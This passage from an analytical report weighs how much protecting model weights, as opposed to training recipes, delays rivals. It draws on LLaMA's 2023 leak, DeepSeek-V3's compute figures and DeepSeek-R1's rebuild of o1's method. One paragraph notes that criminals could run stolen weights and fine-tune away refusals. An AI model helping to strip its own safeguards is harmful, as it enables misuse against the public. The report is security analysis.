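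The other example is Pakistan. According to press reports that Dennis cites with some caution, China gave Pakistan a bomb design and enough enriched uranium for two bombs in 1982. Dennis thinks the gift hardly sped up the program, and American officials said Pakistan took several years to master implosion even with a proven design. If the reports are accurate, a country with both the design and the uranium still needed years of work, though Pakistan had much less industry than the United States.

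AI developers can probably fill such gaps faster. Much of a training recipe is code, which a thief can run just as its owner did if the hardware is similar, whereas someone with a description of an explosive lens still has to cast it. Trial and error also takes fewer resources in AI. Los Alamos used more than 20,000 explosive castings in 18 months of test implosions, while an AI team can try out many of its choices on small models first. The British experience is a better guide to what happens when engineers leave without the code, because Britain had more than twenty people who had been at Los Alamos but nobody who knew about the crucibles.

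## Meta's LLaMA in 2023: a published recipe and leaked weights

In February 2023 Meta published the training recipe for a family of language models called LLaMA, but gave the weights only to researchers it had approved. About a week later the weights leaked, and anyone could download them. Some outsiders used the weights and others rebuilt the models from the recipe, so we can compare how long each approach took. The models are long out of date, but the case is still useful because it separates the two approaches cleanly. The outsiders who rebuilt LLaMA worked mainly from a document, whereas the British bomb builders had people from Los Alamos and few of its records.

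### What Meta published

*LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) described four models with about 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters, or weights, trained only on publicly available data. About two thirds of the data came from CommonCrawl, an archive of web pages, and another 15% from C4, a cleaned-up collection of web text. The rest was code, Wikipedia, books, scientific papers and answers from the Stack Exchange websites. The dataset contained about 1.4 trillion tokens, though the two smaller models trained on only 1 trillion.

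The architecture was a transformer with three modifications, which the team credited to earlier models. The paper also listed each model's number of layers, learning rate and batch size. Specialists would have considered little in the paper secret, and most of the recipe consisted of ordinary decisions that Meta had made well.

The team estimated that training the largest model took 21 days on 2,048 Nvidia A100 chips. That model was competitive with Google's best published models, and the 13-billion-parameter version beat OpenAI's GPT-3 on most tests with less than a tenth of the parameters.

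Touvron and colleagues estimated that they used the 2,048 chips for about five months, or roughly 7.5 million chip-hours. The four final training runs account for 1.8 million of those. The rest presumably went on experiments, abandoned runs and idle machines, and someone who had read the paper could skip a good part of it.

### How the weights got out

Meta decided case by case which researchers could have the weights. CyberScoop reported that someone then posted a download link on the anonymous forum 4chan and that it spread quickly. The link was a torrent, which lets users copy a file from one another, so there was no central copy for Meta to remove. One user asked Meta to add the torrent to its own page for the LLaMA code, and Meta later sent takedown requests. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called it the first time that a major technology company's proprietary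 AI model had leaked to the public.

Meta had already given the weights to outsiders, so the leak is poor evidence of how well a company can guard weights inside its own data center. It is better evidence of what people do with weights once they have them, and there is little other evidence. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, knew of no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. Thefts may still have happened, because copying a file leaves the original in place and the owner may never notice. A company that did notice might prefer not to announce it.

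### Ten days with the weights

People put the weights to use almost immediately. By the time Vice reported the leak, some 4chan users claimed to be running LLaMA on their own machines. The blogger Simon Willison recorded three days of progress in mid-March in *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development*. On Saturday, March 11, a developer reported running the smallest model on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer with 4 GB of memory, at ten seconds per token. On Sunday another developer released a tool for installing LLaMA on a home computer with a single command. On Monday somebody had the model running on a phone at 26 seconds per token, and by Tuesday it was producing a token a second on an older phone.

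These developers made the model fit by quantizing it, which means storing each weight less precisely. Going from 16 bits per weight to 4 shrinks a model with 6.7 billion parameters from about 13 GB to a little over 3 GB. Quantization makes the answers somewhat worse, but it requires no training.

Also on that Monday, a team at Stanford University announced Alpaca, a version of the smallest LLaMA model fine-tuned to follow instructions. The team paid OpenAI less than $500 to have one of its models write 52,000 example instructions and answers, according to Stanford CRFM's *Alpaca* (2023). Fine-tuning LLaMA on them took three hours on eight A100 chips, which would have cost less than $100 at most cloud companies. The Stanford researchers were academics and could have had Meta's approval to use the weights, so Alpaca is evidence of what weights make possible, but not necessarily of the leak's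 effects. Alpaca also depended on OpenAI's model for its training examples.

Other developers soon built chatbots on LLaMA, including Vicuna and OpenAssistant. The Decoder's *OpenLLaMA is a fully open-source LLM, now ready for business* (2023) describes an explosion in open-source chatbot development after Meta's announcement and the leak.

### Three and a half months with the recipe

Meta licensed LLaMA for research only, so companies that wanted to use it commercially had a reason to rebuild it even though the weights were circulating. Together AI, an American company, led a project called RedPajama that began by recreating the training data. It released a dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens in mid-April, about seven weeks after Meta's paper appeared.

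The LLaMA paper gave each data source only about a paragraph. Weber, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *RedPajama*, report that they had to guess which snapshots of CommonCrawl Meta had used, how Meta had built the classifier that picked out high-quality pages, and how strict it had been. They set their own threshold so that the amount of text left over matched Meta's figure. They also had to make up rules for discarding bad code and choose a way to remove duplicate books.

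The team had more trouble with the computer it trained on, Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. Standard AI software no longer supported Summit's processors, so the team had to recompile it and build its own training system. Summit's V100 chips were a generation older than Meta's and could not handle the number format that modern training recipes rely on, so the team had to lower the learning rate. Other projects running at the same time and slow connections between machines limited the team to 3,072 of Summit's more than 27,000 chips.

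Together AI released the finished 7-billion-parameter model on June 6. It averaged 43.1 points on HELM, a set of tests from Stanford, compared with 47.2 for LLaMA. Weber and colleagues blame the lower score on the number format and the gaps in the data description. Another possible cause is that the project copied LLaMA's design less closely than its data, using the architecture of Pythia, an older open model.

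Two researchers at Berkeley, Xinyang Geng and Hao Liu, trained a closer copy called OpenLLaMA. They used RedPajama's dataset and followed Meta's architecture and settings. In early May they released [a first version](#) trained on 200 billion tokens.

Willison (2023), in *3rd May 2023*, called OpenLLaMA the first openly licensed model he had seen that used RedPajama's data. Users then found that the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, was deleting line breaks, so Geng and Liu had to fix it and start training again.

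Geng and Liu finished their 7-billion-parameter model on June 7 and a 13-billion-parameter one on June 15, according to the log in OpenLM Research's *OpenLLaMA* (2023). Averaged over about twenty tests, both scored the same as Meta's models of the same size. That average leaves out two tests on which their own model did suspiciously well. The tokenizer merged repeated spaces, which made these versions unsuitable for writing code. Geng and Liu also thank Gautier Izacard, who co-wrote the LLaMA paper, for discussions, so they may have had help that the paper didn't provide.

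Together AI's *RedPajama training progress at 440 billion tokens* (2023) describes the company's project to train the whole LLaMA family. Neither project got past 13 billion parameters. The table gives Meta's chip-hours for each final run and a rough cost at $4 per chip-hour. That rate is close to the highest consistent with Stanford's figure for Alpaca.

| Parameters | Meta's A100 chip-hours | Cost at $4 an hour | RedPajama finished | OpenLLaMA finished |
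|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 82,432 | $0.3 million | June 6 | June 7 |
| 13 billion | 135,168 | $0.5 million | No | June 15 |
| 33 billion | 530,432 | $2.1 million | No | No |
| 65 billion | 1,022,362 | $4.1 million | No | No |

They most likely stopped because they lacked computing power. RedPajama's 7-billion-parameter run had processed 440 billion tokens by April 24 and 800 billion by May 5, when Together AI published *Releasing 3B and 7B RedPajama-INCITE family of models* (2023). At that pace, a trillion tokens takes a month. The largest LLaMA model took Meta 12 times as many chip-hours to train as the smallest, so training a model that size on the same share of Summit would have taken about a year. Interest may also have faded because Meta released Llama 2 later in 2023.

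### What isolation would have bought

The rebuilders took about 14 weeks from the leak in early March to match the smallest model, while people with the weights needed ten days at most. Had the weights stayed private, the groups that used them would have been delayed by roughly 12 weeks. For the 65-billion-parameter model, the delay would have been more than four months, because neither project had rebuilt it by mid-July, when OpenLLaMA's developers last updated their work.

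Both projects had free computing power and would have taken longer without it. RedPajama used a grant that its partners had won in the fall of 2022, before the LLaMA paper existed, according to Together AI's *RedPajama 7B now available, instruct model outperforms all open 7B models* (2023). Google and the British company Stability AI donated the computing for OpenLLaMA. The rebuilders could also check their progress against the real LLaMA, which a rival working only from a leaked recipe could not do. Together AI gave the availability of LLaMA's weights as one reason for choosing it as a target.

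A large company could have moved much faster. On a cluster like Meta's, the smallest model takes less than two days to train, and all four take 36 days in total. If the company needed seven weeks to assemble the data, as RedPajama did, it could have had the largest model in about ten weeks, or sooner if it already had a good collection of web text. Such companies had little use for LLaMA anyway, because Google already had models about as good. The DeepSeek-V3 case covers how training time depends on a model's size and the number of chips.

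### Groups that cannot train a model

Alpaca cost less than $600 to build from LLaMA's weights. Training the same base model from the recipe would have cost about 500 times as much. The difference is larger for a model as expensive to train as GPT-4. Leaked weights are therefore useful to more people than a leaked recipe, which helps only those who can pay for a training run.

A small state or a rich criminal group could have afforded the few million dollars needed to train the largest LLaMA model. But it would also have needed thousands of chips for weeks, preferably without attracting the cloud company's attention, and engineers who could deal with problems like those on Summit. By contrast, Stanford's team fine-tuned a LLaMA model in an afternoon on eight chips.

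This advantage remains with newer models, even though they are far too large for a phone. A 2 TB file, the size in Dean's forecast, would fit in the memory of 25 chips like those Stanford used. At $4 an hour each, the chips would cost $100 an hour, plus the cost of the extra memory that a running model needs. A fraud ring or a terrorist group could afford that and could fine-tune the model to stop refusing harmful requests.

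Keeping weights from such groups is therefore worthwhile even if large rivals can retrain the model, but how worthwhile depends on what the model can do. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article published after the leak, accepted that spam, scams and propaganda were real risks, but judged that earlier open models had done far more good than harm. LLaMA had little capacity for harm, so the mild consequences of its leak are weak evidence of what would happen if a model that could help with a serious cyberattack leaked. The article also said that criminals would use the leaked weights while careful researchers obeyed Meta's license. Stanford's team, for example, held back Alpaca's weights while it talked to Meta.

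A recipe can also help these groups indirectly, when someone else uses it to train a model and publishes the weights. Geng and Liu did this with OpenLLaMA, so by mid-June a hobbyist who could never have trained the model could download it. A government that secretly rebuilt a rival's model would probably keep it private, but a company that makes open-weight models might well release its version. For a group without a cluster, isolating the original weights therefore delays misuse only until somebody releases an open-weight model of similar ability.

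## DeepSeek-V3: what retraining from a known recipe costs

The groups that rebuilt LLaMA stopped at 13 billion parameters, so their work can't show how long a well-equipped rival would need to rebuild a large model. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (December 2024) helps us estimate that, because it gives the design, settings and chip-hours of a model with 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek also published the weights, so nobody had to rebuild V3. But the report's figures show how much computing training takes when a developer already knows what to do, which is roughly the position of a rival with the complete recipe.

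### Parameters, tokens and days

V3 is a "mixture of experts". Most of its parameters belong to small networks called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them, so the model uses about 37 billion parameters at a time. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Engineers usually estimate the compute with a short rule:

**training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens**

Each parameter takes part in a multiplication and an addition when the model predicts a token, and in about four more operations when the training software works out how to adjust the weights. For V3 the rule gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The time then depends on the chips:

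**training time = training compute ÷ (number of chips × peak speed × utilization)**

Utilization is the fraction of the peak speed that goes into useful work. DeepSeek used 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 chip with slower network connections that Nvidia made to comply with US export controls. An H800 can perform up to 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by the company's engineers, reports a measured utilization of 39%. The formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ ÷ (2,048 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.39), which is about 4.2 million seconds, or 48 days.

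DeepSeek reported 2.664 million chip-hours for this stage, which is 54 days on 2,048 chips. The rule's estimate is too low because it ignores the computation used to compare tokens with one another, which involves no parameters. Zhao and colleagues put the full amount at 250 billion operations per token, whereas the rule gives 222 billion. With their figure, the total is 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the formula gives 54 days. DeepSeek supplied all of these numbers, so the match shows only that they are consistent with each other.

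### What the $5.6 million covers

DeepSeek used another 119,000 chip-hours to teach the model to handle longer texts and 5,000 for post-training. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the total of 2.788 million chip-hours would cost $5.576 million.

The company warned that this figure excludes earlier research and trial runs, some of which the same report describes. To test two of V3's techniques, DeepSeek trained eight smaller models, half with the technique being tested and half without it. By the six-times rule, those eight took about 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP, or 11% of the compute for the final run, and there must have been many others. In post-training, DeepSeek also used a model from its R1 series to teach V3 to reason, and the $5.6 million presumably doesn't include the cost of making that model.

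Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate the rest in *DeepSeek Debates*. They put the total cost of DeepSeek's servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at $944 million. They also noted that one of V3's main techniques, which reduces the memory needed to run the model, took a team several months to develop. Their totals cover more than V3, because DeepSeek shared its chips with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that founded it, and the two used them for trading and serving customers as well as for research.

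The $5.6 million figure is therefore far too low as the cost of developing V3, but it is a sensible starting point for estimating the cost of retraining V3 from the full recipe, since someone with the recipe could skip the research.

### A run the size of Grok 4

In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 135 times V3's compute. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, close to what DeepSeek achieved, 100,000 chips would need 145 days for a run that size. The run would use about 350 million chip-hours and cost roughly $700 million at DeepSeek's rental price.

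The largest training run since Grok 4's release in July 2025 was probably bigger than Grok 4's. According to Epoch AI, the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. A year of growth at that rate from Grok 4 would give 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The trend is a poor guide to any single model, though. Epoch AI has pointed out that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5.

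| Chips | V3 (3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP) | Grok 4 (5 × 10²⁶) | Extrapolated 2026 run (2.5 × 10²⁷) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 52 days | 19 years | 97 years |
| 20,000 | 5 days | 2 years | 10 years |
| 100,000 | 1 day | 145 days | 2 years |
| 500,000 | 5 hours | 29 days | 145 days |

The table assumes that training speed rises in proportion to the number of chips. This is unrealistic for the shortest runs, but the 145-day figure seems about right, since Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days.

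The time a rival needs to retrain a model depends heavily on how many chips it has. Zhao and colleagues designed a network for up to 16,384 chips, but "policy and regulatory constraints" limited them to just over 2,000. A cluster of that smaller size would need 19 years to match Grok 4's compute. Patel and colleagues believed that in January 2025 DeepSeek had access to about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, along with weaker chips. If it had used all 20,000 on one model, it would have needed two years to match that compute.

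Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that the largest developers (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI) each used the equivalent of between 0.6 and 1.7 million H100s in December 2025. A run on 100,000 chips would have taken up between 6% and 16% of each company's total.

A two-year training run is seldom worth starting. If better methods halve the compute needed every eight months, a rival could wait eight months and then finish in twelve, four months earlier than if it had started at once. Epoch AI applied this reasoning to trends in methods, chip prices and budgets to estimate the longest run that makes sense. A company with 20,000 chips would probably do better training a smaller model.

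### Experiments that a rival can skip

Developers spend heavily on working out what should go into the final training run before they start it. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, saying on a podcast that you want to be sure the method is right before paying for a large run.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D computing in 2024. Only 9.6% of that went to the final training runs of released models. They found a similar pattern at two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending before listing in Hong Kong. Final runs took 12.3% of the $216 million that Z.ai spent over a year and 22.6% of the $141 million that MiniMax spent. Meta's final LLaMA runs took about a quarter of the project's chip-hours.

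The OpenAI figure comes from documents the company showed investors in September 2024, so it includes a forecast for the last quarter. The documents also spread research computing over several years, and Epoch AI had to guess how many. The final runs could easily have been 7% or 15% of the total.

Denain and Wu conclude that a rival who learned what works could match the results for a fraction of the original cost. But the rival would not save all of the other 90%. Some of that money paid for research on later models, or for models that OpenAI never released. Some paid for synthetic data, which a rival would have to generate again unless it stole the dataset too. Experiments also use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so they account for a smaller share of the FLOP than of the spending.

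If followers do skip experiments, final runs should take up more of their budgets. MiniMax fits this prediction, but Z.ai doesn't. MiniMax's share also depends heavily on an uncertain estimate for a family of video models, and it falls to about 12% without them. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive. These companies also had at most partial knowledge of OpenAI's recipes, so we can't tell from their spending how much a complete recipe would save.

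A good recipe can also reduce the compute needed for the final training run. GPT-5 roughly matched Grok 4 with a fifth of the compute. A rival with GPT-5's recipe would need about 10²⁶ FLOP to replicate it, which 100,000 chips could supply in a month.

### What a recipe leaves out

The training data is the first thing missing from the published recipe. DeepSeek gave V3's learning rate for every stage of training but described the 14.8 trillion tokens in about a paragraph. Compared with the previous model's data, they included a higher proportion of mathematics and code, more languages and less repetition. DeepSeek didn't list its sources, as Meta had for LLaMA. A rival that already trains large models will have its own collection of text, although that text might not work as well.

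Practice environments for reinforcement learning matter more now than they did for V3. V3's post-training took 5,000 chip-hours, which was 0.2% of the total, or about two and a half hours on the whole cluster. For OpenAI's first reasoning models, Epoch AI assumed that the extra training took between 1% and 30% of the base model's compute. A rival would have to build or buy the environments, which consist of software and collections of tasks.

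V3's experts are spread across many machines, so tokens have to travel between them. Without special scheduling, the chips would have spent about as much time exchanging data as computing. DeepSeek's engineers wrote scheduling software that lets the chips do both at once, and they set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for communication. A rival who copied V3's architecture without this software might take nearly twice as long to train it.

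Much of this work was specific to the H800. DeepSeek sent each token to experts on at most four machines because the links between machines were about a third as fast as those inside them. It also did most of the arithmetic in an 8-bit format, which roughly doubles a chip's theoretical speed. The H800 keeps too few digits when it adds up 8-bit products, which caused errors of almost 2% in one test. To reduce these errors, the engineers moved the running totals to another part of the chip at regular intervals. Someone with different hardware would have to solve such problems again, as the RedPajama team found on Summit. Patel and colleagues reported in early 2025 that DeepSeek had done very little with Huawei's chips.

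Large clusters also break down more often. Zhao and colleagues write that the chance of a single failure stopping the job rises in proportion to the system's size. If a cluster of 2,048 chips had one such failure a week, 100,000 chips of the same quality would have one about every three and a half hours. Other faults silently corrupt the calculation without stopping the job, and can make the model worse. V3's training went smoothly, and DeepSeek never had to return to an earlier version of the weights, but a team running its first very large cluster shouldn't count on the same.

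How much of this a rival lacks depends on whether the code leaked or only an employee's memory of it.

### How long a rebuild would take

Adding these parts together gives a low and a high estimate for a model of Grok 4's size. The low estimate assumes that one of the largest developers, with similar chips, its own data and a copy of the code, uses 200,000 chips at V3's speed. The high estimate assumes a competent follower that has 50,000 chips of a different kind and heard the recipe from a former employee. Denain and Wu assume that H800s reach 15% to 35% of peak speed in ordinary training, so the high estimate uses 25%, or about 2.5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip.

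| Step | Low (months) | High (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing data and software | 1 | 6 |
| Training run | 2.4 | 15 |
| Crashes and restarts | 0 | 3 |
| Remaining post-training and testing | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 4.4 | 27 |

Only the training-run row comes from the formula. The other rows are guesses, though RedPajama's seven weeks of data work and V3's smooth run give them some support. Neither estimate includes the time to acquire chips, which could add a year or more.

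If stolen weights take a month to put to use, isolating the weights delays a follower by about 3 to 26 months. The 26-month figure exaggerates the benefit, because a follower facing a 27-month rebuild would probably catch up sooner another way, as DeepSeek apparently did with o1. The 3-month figure would shrink if training methods leaked early, since a large developer could prepare its data and software in advance.

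How long retraining takes depends as much on the model as on the rival. Under the same assumptions, retraining a model that needs a fifth of Grok 4's compute, as GPT-5 did, would take 2.5 to 13 months. For a model five times larger than Grok 4, the training run alone would take the large developer a year on 200,000 chips, though it would probably have more chips by then.

Reinforcement learning could lengthen all these estimates. It uses chips inefficiently because the model spends much of the time generating answers to learn from. Denain and Wu assume 5% to 20% utilization in their main text and even less in their appendix. If half of the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP went into reinforcement learning at 10% utilization, 100,000 chips would need about a year in total instead of 145 days.

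### Ord's argument about running costs

A thief's gain can be measured in computing costs as well as in months. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, considered the computing costs in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). He argued that weights could become less worth stealing if developers improved their models mainly by letting them work longer on each answer.

Suppose training runs stop growing at about the level of GPT-4, while the computation used to produce answers grows a hundredfold. A thief who takes the weights avoids the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, which was falling about fourfold a year by the figures Ord cites, but still has to pay for every answer. For anyone using the model as widely as the leading companies' customers do, running it would cost far more than training it.

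In Ord's simplified formula, *N* is the number of parameters, *D* the number of training tokens, *d* the number of answers and *I* the number of tokens per answer:

**total compute ≈ N × D + post-training + d × N × I**

Stealing the weights removes the first two terms but not the last. Ord takes 10 trillion training tokens and 1,000 tokens per answer as typical of GPT-4-level models. At those figures, running the model uses more compute than the main training run after 10 billion answers, or after 100 million if answers are a hundred times longer. Ord leaves out constants, and training takes about three times as much compute per token as running a model, so the true thresholds are about three times higher.

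The saving therefore depends on how much the thief plans to use the model. If we ignore post-training, stealing the weights saves 9% of total compute for a company that sells 100 billion answers of 1,000 tokens, and 99.9% for a group that needs 10 million such answers. Zhao and colleagues mention that all of V3 can run at nearly 20 tokens a second on a server that costs about $10,000, roughly one five-hundredth of the training cost. That is too slow for a business, but it produces about 1.7 million tokens a day.

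Part of Ord's scenario has not come about, because training runs kept growing. Training Grok 4 used 10 to 50 times as much compute as Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4o. But the computing used to run models has grown too. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI split its computing about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025, after research had the larger share in 2024.

Ord also considered developers using long, expensive answers to train the next model. His example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, which improved by learning to predict the results of its own lengthy searches. Its network eventually played at about the level of a human professional without searching. Weights trained this way would be more valuable to steal, because the thief would benefit from much of the computation the developer had already done, though Ord doesn't draw that conclusion.

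Ord's argument applies well to the debate about air gaps, because once the recipe has leaked, stealing the weights saves a thief little more than the final training run and the preparation for it. For a model like Grok 4, the run would cost about $700 million, which a large company or a state could pay. But Ord counts only computation, and a rival with plenty of money may care more about the months that preparation and training take, which it can't recover by spending more.

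### Falling costs and the leader's advantage

The cost of matching a given model falls every year even if nothing leaks. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023), which predates reasoning models, describes how this affects competition. Chips give more computation per dollar over time, and better methods get more performance out of the same computation. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to have matched it for a tenth of that.

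Pilz and colleagues distinguish an "access effect", in which more developers can afford a given level of performance over time, from a "performance effect", in which every developer, including the leader, gets a better model for the same money. A developer that spends more than its rivals therefore stays ahead and reaches new capabilities first, even as its older capabilities spread.

V3 is an example of the access effect. By DeepSeek's own tests, it beat Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on most benchmarks. Llama 3.1 had come out five months earlier and needed almost ten times as much compute for each training token. If costs fall fourfold a year, a $700 million run would cost about $5.6 million, V3's budget, after about three and a half years. An air gap can't protect a model's capabilities for much longer than that from a developer that keeps up with published methods.

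Pilz and colleagues' basic model assumes that everyone has equal access to better methods, but they thought that in practice the largest developers would widen their lead by keeping some methods private and by increasing their spending faster than others. Leaks remove the first advantage. A leader with five times its rivals' compute would still come out ahead after its methods leaked, as long as its weights didn't leak too.

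The leader's advantage shrinks when extra performance stops being useful. A model good enough to help with a serious cyberattack remains dangerous even if the leader has a better one. Pilz and colleagues expected the largest developers to discover such capabilities first and thought these developers should use their lead to build defenses, for example by finding and fixing software flaws. But they feared that in some fields, such as biotechnology, defense might not keep up even if the defenders had a better model.

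## OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1: rebuilding a method that was never published

On September 12, 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of its first reasoning model, and kept the training method secret. On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, along with its weights and a long paper on how it had trained the model. As far as outsiders know, DeepSeek had no recipe from OpenAI, whereas the groups that rebuilt LLaMA worked from a published one. The case therefore gives a rough idea of how long a well-equipped developer needs to rebuild a method when it knows little more than that the method works.

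### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) attributed o1's ability to reinforcement learning on its chain of thought, the text a model writes while working on a problem. Scores rose steadily with more of this training and with more time to think about each question. OpenAI plotted both trends for AIME, a mathematics contest for American high school students. On the 2024 problems, GPT-4o got 9% right on the first attempt, o1-preview got 45%, and the full version of o1, which was not yet on sale, got 74%.

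OpenAI did not publish the algorithm, training problems or reward method behind o1. It also hid the raw chains of thought from users, who saw only a model-written summary. Its reasons included user experience, the option of monitoring the raw text for signs of manipulation, and competitive advantage. It did, however, publish a few full chains as examples.

Outsiders soon began working out the rest. Interconnects' *Reverse engineering OpenAI's o1* looked for clues in the announcement's wording. *o1 a technical primer* concluded that o1 had learned to search for solutions within its chain of thought, with no separate search program. These were educated guesses, but the primer's conclusion is close to what DeepSeek later did.

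### How DeepSeek trained R1

In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) started from V3's base model and problems whose answers software can check. For mathematics, the software compared the model's final answer with the known one and gave a reward of 1 if they matched and 0 if they didn't. For programming, it ran the model's code against test cases. The team left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check automatically.

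DeepSeek turned these rewards into training with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that its researchers had introduced earlier. The model answers the same question 16 times, and the software compares each answer's reward with the average for the group:

**advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation**

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. The software then adjusts the weights to make the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If only one answer is correct, its advantage is +3.87, so a rare success has a larger effect. If all 16 are correct or all 16 are wrong, the rewards are identical and the model learns nothing from them. Two other terms in the formula discourage large changes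 in a single update and keep the model near a reference copy, which the team replaced every 400 steps.

Unlike PPO, the usual algorithm, GRPO doesn't need a second model of about the same size to predict rewards. In DeepSeek's comparison, PPO came close to GRPO after careful tuning, so GRPO saved computing and effort but probably wasn't essential.

In the first full-scale experiment, R1-Zero, the team used only this kind of training, with no human examples of reasoning and an extra reward for keeping the reasoning and the answer in separate marked sections. Over 10,400 steps the model produced about 5.3 million answers, and its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches, though nobody had explicitly taught it to. But its reasoning mixed English and Chinese and was hard to read.

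R1 itself went through four more stages. AlpacaEval, in the last column, tests how well a model handles general requests.

| Model | Training | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning on checkable problems | 77.9 | 24.7 |
| Dev1 | Base model fine-tuned on thousands of readable examples | 59.0 | 50.1 |
| Dev2 | Reinforcement learning, with a reward for keeping to one language | 74.0 | 55.8 |
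| Dev3 | Base model fine-tuned on 800,000 examples, mostly of reasoning | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1 | Reinforcement learning, with added rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness | 79.8 | 87.6 |

The readable examples for Dev1 were correct answers from R1-Zero that human annotators and V3 had rewritten. The later stages hardly improved on R1-Zero in mathematics but made the model much better at programming and far more pleasant to use.

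All this took 147,000 chip-hours, about 5% of what V3 had needed. The reinforcement learning for R1-Zero and R1 used 512 chips for less than 12 days in total. As with V3, the chip-hour figure excludes experiments, and most of the months between o1-preview and R1 must have gone to experiments and data preparation. The team first tried models of 7 and 16 billion parameters and got no meaningful improvement on AIME. The method began to work only when they moved to models of 32 billion parameters or more.

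### Four months or eight and a half

Published estimates of DeepSeek's delay differ by a factor of two. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts it at 4.3 months. For each benchmark, it sets score thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and measures the time between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to cross each one. R1 crossed several thresholds that o1-preview had been the first to cross, and 4.3 months is the time between their release dates.

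*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), a comparison by the research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the lag at 8.5 months. It averages scores from several benchmarks into one index, on which R1 started 12.1 points behind. R1-0528, an updated version released in May 2025, closed that gap.

A model can pass a rival on some tests long before it matches the rival's average. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, far above o1-preview's 44.6%, but on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, it scored 71.5% to o1-preview's 73.3%. The threshold method also favors whichever model has a lucky run, as its authors acknowledge.

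There may also be a simpler reason. The 8.5 months are counted from the release of o1-preview, but Cloutier and colleagues call the model they compared with R1 just "o1". If they tested the stronger version from December 2024, R1-0528 caught up with it in five to six months.

The shorter figure is the better estimate of how long the method took to rebuild, and even that is probably too long. DeepSeek used a model from the R1 series in V3's post-training, so it had a working version by December 2024, three and a half months after OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI's lead was longer than any of these figures because it had the method before it had a product. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much earlier it had the method, but Cloutier and colleagues note that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release.

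### Where DeepSeek could have got the method

DeepSeek may already have been developing a similar method. It had GRPO, and Cloutier and colleagues write that by mid-2024 every major lab was publishing research on using more computation to answer a question. Guo and colleagues also report an experiment with a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model from August 2024. After reinforcement learning, it scored 22.3% on AIME, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary chat version. They chose this model because it was older than o1 and couldn't have learned from o1's reasoning. If they ran the experiment before o1-preview came out, DeepSeek discovered at least the core of the method independently. However, their wording leaves unclear whether August 2024 is the date of the experiment or only of the model.

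OpenAI's announcement would have helped in any case. Every competitor learned from it that reinforcement learning on reasoning worked and that more compute made it work better. A team that knew this had reason to try a bigger model when its small ones showed no improvement. DeepSeek's failures with small models fit this account, but DeepSeek doesn't date them in its paper, so they may have come before the announcement. Soviet physicists benefited similarly from a British report that a uranium bomb was feasible.

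Distillation from o1 fits the evidence less well. OpenAI had hidden o1's raw chains of thought, so a customer could copy only the summaries and final answers. The raw chains would have been very useful to a rival. In DeepSeek's own tests, reinforcement learning brought a 32-billion-parameter open-weight model to 47% on AIME, while fine-tuning the same model on R1's output brought it to 72.6%.

Guo and colleagues say that the training text for DeepSeek's base model consisted only of web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data. But they acknowledge that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned from those models indirectly. They say they did not intentionally include OpenAI's output in the "cooldown", the last phase of training the base model. DeepSeek repeated this in the supplement to the Nature version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes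 reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025).

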